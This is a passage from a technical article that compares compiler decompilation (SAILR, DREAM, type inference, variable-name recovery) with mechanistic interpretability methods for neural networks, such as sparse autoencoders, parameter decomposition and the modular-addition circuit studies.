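        goto L1;                /* from jump threading */
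    }
    refresh_jobs();
    if (!a1)
        goto L2;
L1:
    fast_unlock();
L2:
    complete_job();
    log_workers();
    return job_status(a1);
```

Only the first of the three gotos was in the source. The last one appears because Phoenix lacks a shape for that form of `if`.

### Running the optimizations backwards

SAILR, developed by Basque and colleagues, undoes the optimization instead of disguising its effects. It first structures the function in the usual way to find where gotos appear, then searches the code around them. In `schedule_job`, it finds two calls to `refresh_jobs()` that read and write the same locations. It extends the match to as many neighbouring statements as it can, and checks that both copies lead to the same place and that at least one gets there by a goto. It then merges the copies and adds conditions after the merged code so that each path still goes where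 it went before. Here the added condition simplifies to `if (a1)`, the test that GCC had bypassed. According to the documentation of angr, the open-source analysis platform that includes SAILR, the algorithm structures the graph repeatedly so that each decision can take account of how the output would look at that point. The result for `schedule_job` has the same control flow as the source, including its single goto.

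The nine kinds of transformation call for different remedies:

| Transformation | What GCC does | How SAILR reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump threading | Copies code so that one path can skip a test | Merges the copies and restores the test |
| Software thread cache reordering | Copies code to keep frequently used paths together | Merges the copies |
| Loop header optimizations | Moves a test out of a loop to run it less often | Merges the copies |
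| Common subexpression elimination | Keeps one copy of a repeated expression and jumps to it | Gives each jump its own copy |
| Switch conversion | Simplifies `switch` cases that only assign values | Gives each jump its own copy |
| Cross jumping | Merges identical code, such as several `return -1` lines | Gives each jump its own copy |
| Switch lowering | Turns a `switch` into nested comparisons | Rebuilds the `switch` from comparisons of one value with constants |
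| Built-in inlining | Replaces a call such as `strcmp` with faster instructions | The paper describes no dedicated remedy |
| Nonreturning functions | Leaves out the path after a call such as `exit()` | Identifies the calls that never return |

Several of these reversals rely on guesses about what the programmer wrote. If two paths share a `return -1`, the source may have had two such lines that GCC merged, or one line reached by a deliberate goto, and the binary is the same either way. SAILR copies shared code only up to an arbitrary limit, which preserves some clean-up gotos like the one in `schedule_job`.

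Compilers can also apply several optimizations to the same code, and SAILR then has to undo them in reverse order. In the Coreutils program `fmt`, GCC copied a function call and then replaced a variable in one copy with its known value, 75. The two copies no longer matched, so SAILR had to put the variable back before it could merge them.

### Tidier code that is further from the source

A decompiler can also get rid of gotos without asking where they came from. Yakdan, Eschweiler and colleagues (2015), in *No More Gotos*, built a decompiler called DREAM that never prints one. They had counted 1,571 gotos in Hex-Rays' output for a sample of the Zeus malware, about one for every 32 lines, and they argued that such code is hard for both people and analysis programs to handle. DREAM works out the full condition under which execution reaches each block and wraps the block in an `if` with that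 condition. It then combines blocks whose conditions overlap or are opposites. In `schedule_job`, the middle of the function becomes:

```c
    if (!a0 || !a1)
        refresh_jobs();
    if (a1 && (!a0 || EARLY_EXIT != a2))
        fast_unlock();
```

The source said only `if (fast)` before `fast_unlock()`.

To measure the difference, Basque and colleagues compared the control-flow graphs of decompiled functions with those of the source. Their edit distance is roughly the number of blocks and jumps one would have to add or remove to turn one graph into the other. They tested 7,355 functions from 26 Debian packages, using their own versions of Phoenix, DREAM and an algorithm from the decompiler rev.ng:

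| | Gotos | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1,367 | 0 |
| SAILR | 2,673 | 22.64 |
| Hex-Rays | 6,115 | 22.52 |
| Ghidra | 6,575 | 25.50 |
| Phoenix | 8,497 | 22.64 |
| DREAM | 0 | 45.99 |
| rev.ng | 0 | 71.29 |

Tidier decompiled code can be a worse reconstruction of the source. DREAM's output contains no gotos, but it is twice as far from the source as Hex-Rays' output and has about seven times as many logical operators as the source.

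The table is less informative about the gap between SAILR and Hex-Rays. The edit distance is approximate because the exact calculation is too slow for large functions, and for one large function it gave 306 when the exact distance was as low as 4. Phoenix also has three times as many spurious gotos as SAILR but the same score, so the measure is barely sensitive to them. The better evidence for SAILR is that it produces less than half as many gotos as Hex-Rays while its graph is no further from the source.

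SAILR was built using knowledge of GCC 9, but it also worked on code from older and newer versions of GCC and from Clang, another compiler. On a small library compiled with Microsoft's compiler, it produced 12 gotos compared with Hex-Rays' 14, but its edit distance was slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues face a similar temptation when they keep the shortest D-RASP program that is faithful enough. This favors tidy programs, and there is no source program they could check to see whether they have simplified too much.

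### Recognizing code that someone already understands

Decompilers don't need to reverse the compiler's work on a function that someone has already explained. Library functions can make up most of a small binary, as in Cifuentes and Gough's "hello world" program. Decompilers therefore use catalogues of signatures, which are byte patterns for common library functions, with gaps for addresses that vary between programs. When a function matches, the decompiler prints a name such as `strcmp` and the analyst can skip the body. The match also supplies the argument types and sometimes a fact that affects the control-flow graph, such as that `exit` never returns. Signatures fail if the program used a different version of the library, or if the compiler inlined the function, meaning it copied the function's body into the code that calls it.

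The reverse engineer Florian Magin argues that people can do this work only because tools developed over a few decades automate the routine parts. Automatic analysis of a large binary can run for hours before anyone starts reading. Magin thinks interpretability will need similar tools to find known patterns in a network and replace each with a single named unit, and suggests that induction heads may be the first such pattern.

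Some patterns, such as induction heads, do recur in many language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) cites work that found successor heads, which map "Monday" to "Tuesday", in several families of models. But induction heads in two networks need not have a single weight in common, whereas two copies of `strcmp` from one library are nearly identical byte for byte. Reordering a network's neurons, for example, changes the weight file but not what the network computes. A tool therefore has to recognize these heads by what they do. To find induction heads, it can give the model an input that repeats a random sequence and look for heads that attend to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one.

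Magin also points out that compilers usually keep functions separate to save space, and expects functions to be less cleanly separated in networks. Huang and colleagues' small catalogue of hand-written primitives covered only a minority of the operations.

### What there is to invert in training

SAILR is possible because GCC applies a finite list of passes whose code anyone can read. Training has no such list. Gradient descent starts from random weights, then many thousands of times it measures the network's error on some examples and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. Reversing every step perfectly would only recover the initial random weights.

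A decompiler for networks could still use knowledge of which solutions training tends to find. If every network trained on some task ended up with the same algorithm, the decompiler could check for that algorithm, much as a software decompiler checks for the division idiom. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

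Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Many of these networks place each number *a* on a circle, at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a whole multiple of 2π/59. An earlier study had found a network that then adds the two angles, and Zhong and colleagues call this algorithm the clock. Its score for a candidate answer *c* is

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

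which is highest when *c* is the correct sum. They also found networks with a different algorithm, the pizza, which takes the point midway between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the answer depends on which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The score becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles with different values of *w*. When Zhong and colleagues left one pizza network with a single circle, it answered 33 percent of inputs correctly. With three circles, it answered 91 percent correctly.

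The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which are easy for an MLP. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that ranged from fixed, uniform attention to ordinary attention, and found that networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as it increased. Wider networks switched at a higher setting. Some networks learned other solutions, and by a strict test only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all.

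*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats the clock and the pizza as versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each neuron responds to a set of possible answers, and the network combines neurons with different frequencies until one answer stands out. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which guarantees, for example, that 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The paper compares the clock and the pizza to different machine code for the same algorithm.

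In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) doubt that the clock occurs in practice. They examined hundreds of trained networks and also found the pizza's disc in those with ordinary attention, including one that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. The exception, a design that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors, forms a torus. The disc is a flattened version of that torus.

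The training method also affects how many neurons carry a computation. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of computing and applying weight updates, using networks with 256 neurons in the measured layer. Every method that led to correct answers on new inputs produced the same angle-based algorithm. The standard method used the equivalent of about 154 neurons, and giving every neuron an equally strong learning signal raised the number to 254. The standard method includes weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero, and neurons with a weak learning signal cannot counteract it. This concentration into fewer neurons is about as close as training comes to the effect of a named compiler pass. It is partly reversible, since applying the equal signal to a finished network spread the computation out again without reducing accuracy.

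On this evidence, training determines the broad algorithm for modular addition more consistently than the details. That is encouraging for decompilation, and it fits the D-RASP results, in which differently wired networks could yield the same program. But modular addition is an unusually clean task, and the number of algorithms counted depends on how detailed the descriptions are.

### Several explanations for one network

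In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) raise the harder problem that a single network may fit several incompatible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit inside it, and 85 of these circuits computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to describe the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent descriptions per circuit.

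One neuron can be interpreted as two different logic gates, depending on which activations count as "true". Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron computes OR if anything above 0 counts as "true", and AND if only 2 does.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could implement it. They tested each candidate by changing a variable in the algorithm and the matching activations in the network, then checking whether the outputs changed in the same way. They tried two algorithms for XOR, and both passed, fitting the network in 159 ways in total. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first method rose from 38 to 910,000.

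Two explanations of the same neural network can differ on what a neuron computes. Decompiling a binary is less ambiguous, because although many C programs can compile to the same bytes, they all make the processor compute the same values.

The result has limits. XOR of two bits has only four clean inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. Many of the 85 circuits may also be backups for one another rather than competing explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a network with two parallel pathways, each sufficient alone. A circuit with either pathway passes the usual test, but intervening on single components gives a unique answer in that case.

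*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) argues that the test of matching changes becomes vacuous if the mapping from activations to variables can be arbitrarily complicated. The exact translation into D-RASP avoids this extreme because only linear formulas connect its variables to the residual stream, though pruning then loosens that connection.

Studies of real language models differ on whether the circuits they find are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most circuits shared were enough for at least 99 percent of the performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues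 conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied seven choices in the analysis, found that its circuits were not interchangeable.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested models on questions that need two facts, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. Overwriting 12 neurons with their values from a question about the film's main character made a model prefer "Simba". In 17 of 28 such cases across three models, two separate subsets of the 12 neurons could each switch the preference alone. This was more common when the model had been less sure of its answer, although Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results. A single program could describe this kind of redundancy.

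Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique. It may be enough for an explanation to predict what a network will do and let someone change it. An auditor who wants to rule out some hidden behavior needs more, because two explanations that agree on every tested input can still disagree on an untested one.

### Checkpoints and training data

Developers usually save copies of a network's weights, called checkpoints, during training. These resemble the compiler's intermediate files, which Basque and colleagues used to trace each goto to its cause. An analyst who has only a finished binary doesn't have those files. Unlike GCC's first intermediate file, which is close to the source, a network's first checkpoint contains only random values.

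Later checkpoints can be easier to read than early ones. Sager and colleagues' standard network fitted its training examples long before it could add new pairs of numbers. When it first fitted them, nearly all its neurons had outgoing weights of similar strength. By the time it could add new pairs, the computation had concentrated in the equivalent of about 60 percent of the neurons, and it changed little after that. An analyst with the checkpoints could see which neurons dropped out of the computation and focus on the others.

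Training data can help too. To test whether Pythia handles rare words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues had to count how often each token occurred in its training text, which they could do because that text is public. Most companies publish neither the checkpoints nor the training data of their leading models, so outside analysts have to work without either, and often without the weights too.

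## Finding the variables

A running program keeps its state in registers and memory, and a running network keeps it in activations. Both states are long lists of numbers, and nobody can follow the computation without first dividing the list into parts that each have their own meaning. Olah suggests that for networks this division is arguably "the central task". He says a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds it terrifying to imagine a program whose memory does not divide into coherent variables at all.

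### One register, several variables

A compiler keeps a variable in a register, in a slot on the stack (the memory that holds a function's working data), or elsewhere in memory. It can reuse any of these places once it no longer needs the old value. In `fib`, the register `ax` first holds `x - 1`, which the function passes to the recursive call. When the call returns, `ax` holds the result. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes optimized functions in which a register first holds a pointer (a memory address) and later holds an integer.

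Many decompilers handle this by giving a register a new name at each write, so that `ax` becomes `ax1`, `ax2` and so on. This notation is called static single assignment. Where two paths through the function meet, a special operation joins the names from each path.

Unoptimized code usually locates stack variables by their distance from a fixed reference point, the frame pointer. To free a register, compilers often drop the frame pointer and instead measure from the top of the stack, which moves whenever the function pushes or pops a value. As Zheng and colleagues point out, one variable may then appear at `rsp+0x10` and later at `rsp+0x18`, and a decompiler that loses track of the movement will report two variables.

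Once it has separated the values, the decompiler infers each value's type from how the program uses it. A value used as an address must be a pointer. *TRex* (Bosamiya, Woo and Parno, 2025) describes a tool that records every operation it finds on a value, such as 32-bit addition or copying 8 bits. The comparison `a < b` also implies that `a` and `b` have the same type, but the addition `b + c` does not imply this for `b` and `c`, since `b` could be a pointer and `c` an offset.

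The resulting record rarely matches a C type exactly. If a function multiplies a number but never divides it, the record contains no division, but a reader would still want to see `int`. So TRex looks for the smallest set of C types that together allow all the recorded operations. Bosamiya and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard and use an approximate method that is fast enough in practice.

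### Structures that appear only as offsets

Programmers group related variables into structures. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a structure `Point` with two integer fields, `x` and `y`, which a program fills in through a pointer:

```
pp->x = 3;      movl $3, (%rax)      write 3 at the address in rax
pp->y = 4;      movl $4, 4(%rax)     write 4 four bytes further on
```

In the machine code, the field `y` has become the 4 in `4(%rax)`. The same instruction could write to the second element of an array of integers. Hex-Rays did not recover the structure and declared two unrelated variables, `v8` and `v9`, giving `v8` a one-byte type.

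Sometimes machine code doesn't contain enough information for any decompiler to recover the original variables and their types. Bosamiya and colleagues wrote one function that stores its argument in two separate local variables and another that stores it in the two fields of a structure. GCC compiled both to the same machine code. It also produced identical code for a function that returns the address of the *i*th character in a string and one that adds two 64-bit integers. The code that calls these functions might help distinguish them, but one can construct similar pairs of larger programs. Even where the compiler preserves a distinction, the program may not use it. If a function receives a pointer to a structure and reads only the first field, a decompiler can't tell from that function alone that the structure has other fields.

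Bosamiya and colleagues conclude that a decompiler should aim for types that fit the program's observable behavior, whether or not they match the source. They designed a measure for this purpose, and TRex scored better on it than Ghidra for 123 of 125 binaries.

### How often the types are right

Other researchers still compare recovered types with the source, because debugging information makes that easy. *Benchmarking Binary Type Inference Techniques in Decompilers* (Soni, Dutcher and colleagues, 2025) tested five tools on C programs from the NixOS package collection. Hex-Rays did best, but found and correctly typed only 36 percent of the variables in unoptimized programs and 50 percent in optimized ones.

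The higher figure does not mean that optimization helps, because Soni and colleagues counted only stack variables. The optimized programs had 3,492 of these, compared with 28,564 in the unoptimized ones. Hex-Rays also reported 4,875 stack variables in the optimized programs that the debugging information did not list. Most of the tools were good at finding the size of a simple variable but much worse at finding what a pointer points to and how long an array is.

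Tools that learn from existing code can score far higher. Seidel, Thomas and Rieck (2026), in *Practical Type Inference*, present XTRIDE, which looks up the code around each variable in a database of decompiled programs whose types are known. It got 90 percent of types right on a standard test set. However, it had seen many of the test functions during training, and on the rest its accuracy was 69 percent. It can only ever suggest types from its database, so it suits common libraries better than unfamiliar malware. (ByteTR, the tool in *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025), follows variables from one function into the next and reaches an average precision of 76 percent, but it sorts them into a fixed set of types.)

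In the newest of these systems, a language model guesses the layout of a structure and tests the guess by running the code. *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hash table with an eight-byte field that could be a pointer or a 64-bit integer. LOHRE runs the function once with a valid pointer in the field and once with an integer. The first run finishes normally, but the second crashes when the code uses the integer as an address, so the field is almost certainly a pointer.

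| Tool | Tested on | Variable types right | Structures right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex-Rays (Soni and colleagues) | Stack variables, unoptimized | 36% | 20% (by name) |
| Hex-Rays (Soni and colleagues) | Stack variables, optimized | 50% | 17% (by name) |
| XTRIDE (Seidel and colleagues) | Functions seen in training | 98% | – |
| XTRIDE (Seidel and colleagues) | Functions not seen in training | 69% | – |
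| LOHRE (Jiang and colleagues) | RealType, a set of C programs | 56% | 58% (by layout) |
| LOHRE (Jiang and colleagues) | Windows system services | 42% | 36% (by layout) |

The rows come from different test sets, so they are only roughly comparable. Within Jiang and colleagues' own tests, though, running the code clearly helped. When it did not run the code, LOHRE recovered only 19 percent of the structure layouts in RealType. On the Windows services, its accuracy fell from 36 to 10 percent when it could not combine evidence from different functions, because each function tends to use only a few fields of a shared structure. Fields that no function uses may leave no trace.

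### Why neurons make poor variables

The obvious way to divide a network's activations into variables is to treat each neuron as one. Olah gives a reason this might work. Most bytes in a computer's memory represent a single thing, partly because processors have instructions that operate on whole bytes. Similarly, the nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each neuron separately, which makes features more likely to line up with neurons.

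Many neurons are nevertheless polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence and finds that attention heads are no better as units. There is even less reason to treat individual entries of the residual stream as units, since no nonlinear function acts on them one by one.

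The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It can do this by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. Take a layer with two neurons and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

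The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of all active features. To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction:

| Active features | Activations | Reading for 1 | Reading for 2 | Reading for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

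If only feature 1 is active, the other two readings are negative. Many networks use a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes this interference and leaves 1, 0, 0. With two active features, the function leaves 0.5, 0.5, 0, which identifies the right features but at half their strength. If all three are active, they cancel out, and later layers receive the same input as if none were active.

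This arrangement helps the network more than it hurts as long as the features are rare. Suppose each feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. When feature 1 is active, the chance that another is active too is only about 2 percent. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small trained networks adopted arrangements like this triangle when features were rare enough. But the two neurons are no use as variables, because the first responds to all three features, positively to one and negatively to the others.

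### Packed bits and overlapping directions

Programs also squeeze several variables into one place. MS-DOS stored a file's date in a single 16-bit number, with five bits for the day, four for the month and seven for the number of years since 1980. For 25 December 1995, the number is

$$15 \times 512 + 12 \times 32 + 25 = 8089$$

To get the month, a program shifts 8089 right by five bits, which leaves 252, and keeps the last four bits, which make 12. A reverse engineer who sees only 8089 can't tell what it means, but the shift and the mask in the code show which bits hold the month. The packing is also exact, so changing the day never alters the month, however many dates the program handles.

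Both kinds of decompiler thus have to do the same job of segmentation, but it is harder for networks for two reasons. First, a network's features have no fixed boundaries, since a feature can lie along any direction, and they interfere with one another. Second, the number of neurons doesn't cap the number of features the way a program's memory caps the number of variables it can hold at once. Two neurons could hold three features, five, or more, with interference growing as features are added, so the analyst doesn't know how many variables to look for.

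### Splitting the activations

Researchers have responded to superposition in three main ways. The most widely used is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations *x* of the network they want to understand. It computes a long list of feature strengths *f* and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

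ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so the autoencoder learns to reconstruct each activation vector from few features.

The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could come from features 1 and 2 at strength 1, or from all three at strengths 1.2, 1.2 and 0.2, because adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. The penalty favors the first combination because its strengths have the smaller sum. If all three features were equally active, they would cancel out and the autoencoder would detect none. So the method works only if the network's features are sparse.

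In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to split a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer into more than 4,000 features, including one for DNA sequences and one for legal language. The following year, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features. Of the three approaches, only sparse autoencoders have been applied to models as large as Claude 3 Sonnet.

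The main weakness of sparse autoencoders is that the features they find depend on how the autoencoder is set up. The researcher chooses the number of features in advance, and a larger autoencoder often splits one feature into several. Bricken and colleagues found a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which became three in a larger autoencoder, one of them mostly for digits. In the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, about two thirds of the features were never active in a large sample of text. The features also depend on the random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features from different starting weights on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only about 30 percent of the features recurred from one to the next. This makes the features hard to trust, as a decompiler's variables would be if they changed each time it ran on the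 same binary.

The second weakness is that sparse autoencoders describe what a network represents but not how it computes. The interpretability company Goodfire makes this point in its *Paper Summary* to support a different approach, taking apart the weights themselves.

### Splitting the weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

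$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W x = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x)$$

Each piece reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows superposition.

Any matrix can be split this way, usually in infinitely many ways. A matrix that copies a two-dimensional vector is the sum of two pieces, one for each axis, but also two thirds of the sum of the three pieces $v_1 v_1^\top$, $v_2 v_2^\top$ and $v_3 v_3^\top$ from the triangle. So we cannot tell from the weights alone whether the network is passing on two variables or three.

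VPD chooses among the possibilities by looking at how the network uses its weights on real text. For each input, a second network predicts which pieces matter, and training pushes the number of such pieces down. It must be possible to remove any combination of the other pieces without changing the output. Suppose a connection with weight 0 has been split into pieces of +5 and −5. Removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so this split fails. An earlier version of the method tried random combinations, while VPD searches for the most damaging ones. Bushnaq and colleagues credit this search with making the pieces more faithful to the network's mechanism.

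VPD split the 24 matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters into roughly 10,000 pieces. Many of the pieces have recognizable roles. For example, to complete "the princess lost" with "her", the model uses some pieces that carry gender information forward from "princess" and others that respond to the verb. VPD also revealed attention computations that several heads share, which are difficult to see when examining one head at a time.

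Goodfire tested this understanding by changing the model. One piece recognizes the eyes of emoticons such as `:(`. The researchers changed that piece's output to favor the letter "o", and the model then predicted shocked faces for all emoticons. The edit required no training and had few side effects, although conventional retraining performed somewhat better.

It is doubtful whether VPD works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They showed a language model four text samples on which a piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20 percent of the time for VPD's pieces, which is no better than guessing, and 62 percent of the time for pieces from their own method, ASPD.

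ASPD ties each piece of the weights to one feature in the activations and checks the result at the matrix instead of at the network's final output. Cao and colleagues used it on models as large as Qwen-3-8B. They also retraced a circuit that earlier researchers had found, connecting pieces of attention heads in different layers. However, their comparison with VPD covers only one matrix in each of three models. They also left out VPD's removal tests, which had given mixed or negative results in their experiments, so there is less assurance that the network uses the pieces ASPD finds. ASPD probably also shares some of the arbitrariness of sparse autoencoders, because it relies on features much like theirs.

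VPD may also be limited because it tells mechanisms apart by when the network depends on them. One commenter on the LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* expected it to struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all in use at every position of every text.

### Training networks that are easier to split

Soni and colleagues told the compiler to keep the frame pointer in optimized programs because they could not match stack variables reliably without it. Someone who controls a network's training can similarly make the network easier to analyze. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A feature spread over many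 neurons needs many connections to write and read it, so limiting the connections favors keeping each feature in one place.

They then removed every part of a model that it did not need for a given task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall performance. One task was to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double, which are probably the same two variables a programmer would choose. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second.

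This approach avoids having to recover hidden variables from a network, but Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. For existing models, they tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with connections that translate between the two sets of activations, but those results are preliminary. Sparse weight decomposition, a 2026 method that Cao and colleagues attribute to Yan and co-authors, looks for a sparse description of existing weights. Cao and colleagues consider its results hard to interpret.

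### Doing without hidden variables

D-RASP challenges Olah's claim that finding variables is the central task. Huang and colleagues decompiled small transformers without using a sparse autoencoder or otherwise searching for features, because their translation expresses everything in terms of tokens and positions, whose meaning is known from the start.

Olah had already noted that one can describe every operation in an attention-only transformer in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, much as one can describe some functions using only their arguments and return value. D-RASP extends this idea to MLPs. Its variables, such as `a1` in the copying program, get their labels from the vocabulary, so nobody had to work out which directions in the residual stream encode them.

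Writing a program without intermediate variables can make it much longer. For example, a program might compute `y = x + 1`, then square `y`, then square the result, and so on. With a variable for each step, ten squarings take ten lines. Written only in terms of `x`, they take a single expression in which `x + 1` appears 1,024 times. The same effect produced the sixteen million lines in the program for Huang and colleagues' four-layer network. Pruning could shorten that program because the network used very few of the possible paths. Pruning is unlikely to help as much with a language model that draws on thousands of features at once.

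The second limit is that D-RASP, too, can have unlabelled variables when one MLP uses another's output. For example, if an MLP in a language model computes whether a passage is legal writing, someone still has to discover what its output means.

Olah's claim therefore looks too strong for shallow networks trained on one task and about right for language models. Even in language models, finding the variables may involve more than finding directions. The networks that learned modular addition place each number on a circle, which takes two coordinates. A method that assumes one direction per variable could report these coordinates as separate features, much as Hex-Rays turned the two fields of `Point` into `v8` and `v9`. Bushnaq and colleagues allow for this by grouping pieces that work together into larger components, although they rarely needed the grouping to understand their small model.

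## Recovering names

A decompiler can find a program's variables without recovering their names. For the Fibonacci function, dcc had to use the placeholders `proc_1`, `arg0` and `loc1`. Placeholders make code hard to read, because programmers use names to record what each value is for.

### What stripping removes

A compiler can add debugging information to a binary on request. This information lists the program's functions and variables, with their names, types and storage locations. The processor doesn't use it, so software companies usually remove it before release, leaving a stripped binary. A stripped binary still contains messages to the user. If the program uses shared libraries, it also contains the names of the library functions it calls, such as `printf`, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to the libraries.

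No analysis can work out a lost name from the machine code. If `fib` had been named `rabbits`, the compiler would have produced the same fifty bytes. A tool can only guess from how the program uses the function or variable. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) points out that people tend to write similar code in similar contexts, so these guesses can be good. For example, a variable that goes up by 1 on each pass through a loop was probably called `i`.

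Even a sensible guess at a name will often differ from the original. *REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) cites a finding that two developers pick the same name for the same function only 6.9 percent of the time. Many programmers would have named `fib`'s argument `n` instead of `x`.

### From rules to language models

The simplest tools name variables using rules based on types and known library calls. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) gives the example of a function that sends a network packet. The decompiler named one variable `n`, which suggests a length. The source had called it `ip_hdrlen`, the length of the packet's IP header. No rule applied to another variable, so the decompiler called it `v29`.

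Later tools learn from examples, which are easy to produce. Researchers compile open-source programs, decompile them, and use debugging information to match each placeholder with the original name. *DIRE* (2019) describes a neural network that was trained on code from 164,632 binaries and recovered the exact original name up to 74.3 percent of the time. Its successor, DIRTY, uses a transformer and also predicts types.

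Those figures depended heavily on functions that appeared in both the training and the test data. Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024) report in *Len or index or count, anything but v1* that without the repeated functions, accuracy on DIRTY's data fell from 57.5 to 31.8 percent for DIRE and from 66.4 to 36.9 percent for DIRTY. Prediction is also least useful for functions seen in training, because signatures can already identify them. DIRTY's evaluation also counted a placeholder such as `v2` as correct if the variable had no counterpart in the source. When Pal and colleagues removed these cases from a test on their own data, DIRTY's accuracy fell from 38 to about 19 percent.

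The VarBERT system first learns to fill in blanked-out names in 5.2 million functions of human-written source code, then trains on decompiled code. For optimized programs, the first step raised its accuracy on new functions from 40 to 54 percent. Its accuracy was 42 percent on functions from binaries it had not trained on at all. VarBERT also predicts, with 80 to 90 percent accuracy, whether a variable existed in the source or is a by-product of decompilation.

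Function names need a different approach because many occur only once. *AGNOMIN* (Achamyeleh, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how early tools chose from a fixed list of known names and so could never produce a new one. Later tools write a name piece by piece or predict a set of words that describe the function.

### How close the guesses come

Published scores for these tools are hard to compare. Won and colleagues mention one that scored 0.715 on its developers' own data and less than half that in a rival's comparison. They built REBENCH as a common test, compiling 96 projects for four kinds of processor at four optimization levels, with and without debugging information. They used the debugging information to record which variable occupies each byte of a function's stack. They then decompiled the stripped version, replaced the names with placeholders such as `VAR1`, and used the byte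 record as an answer key. They also removed duplicate functions and very short ones.

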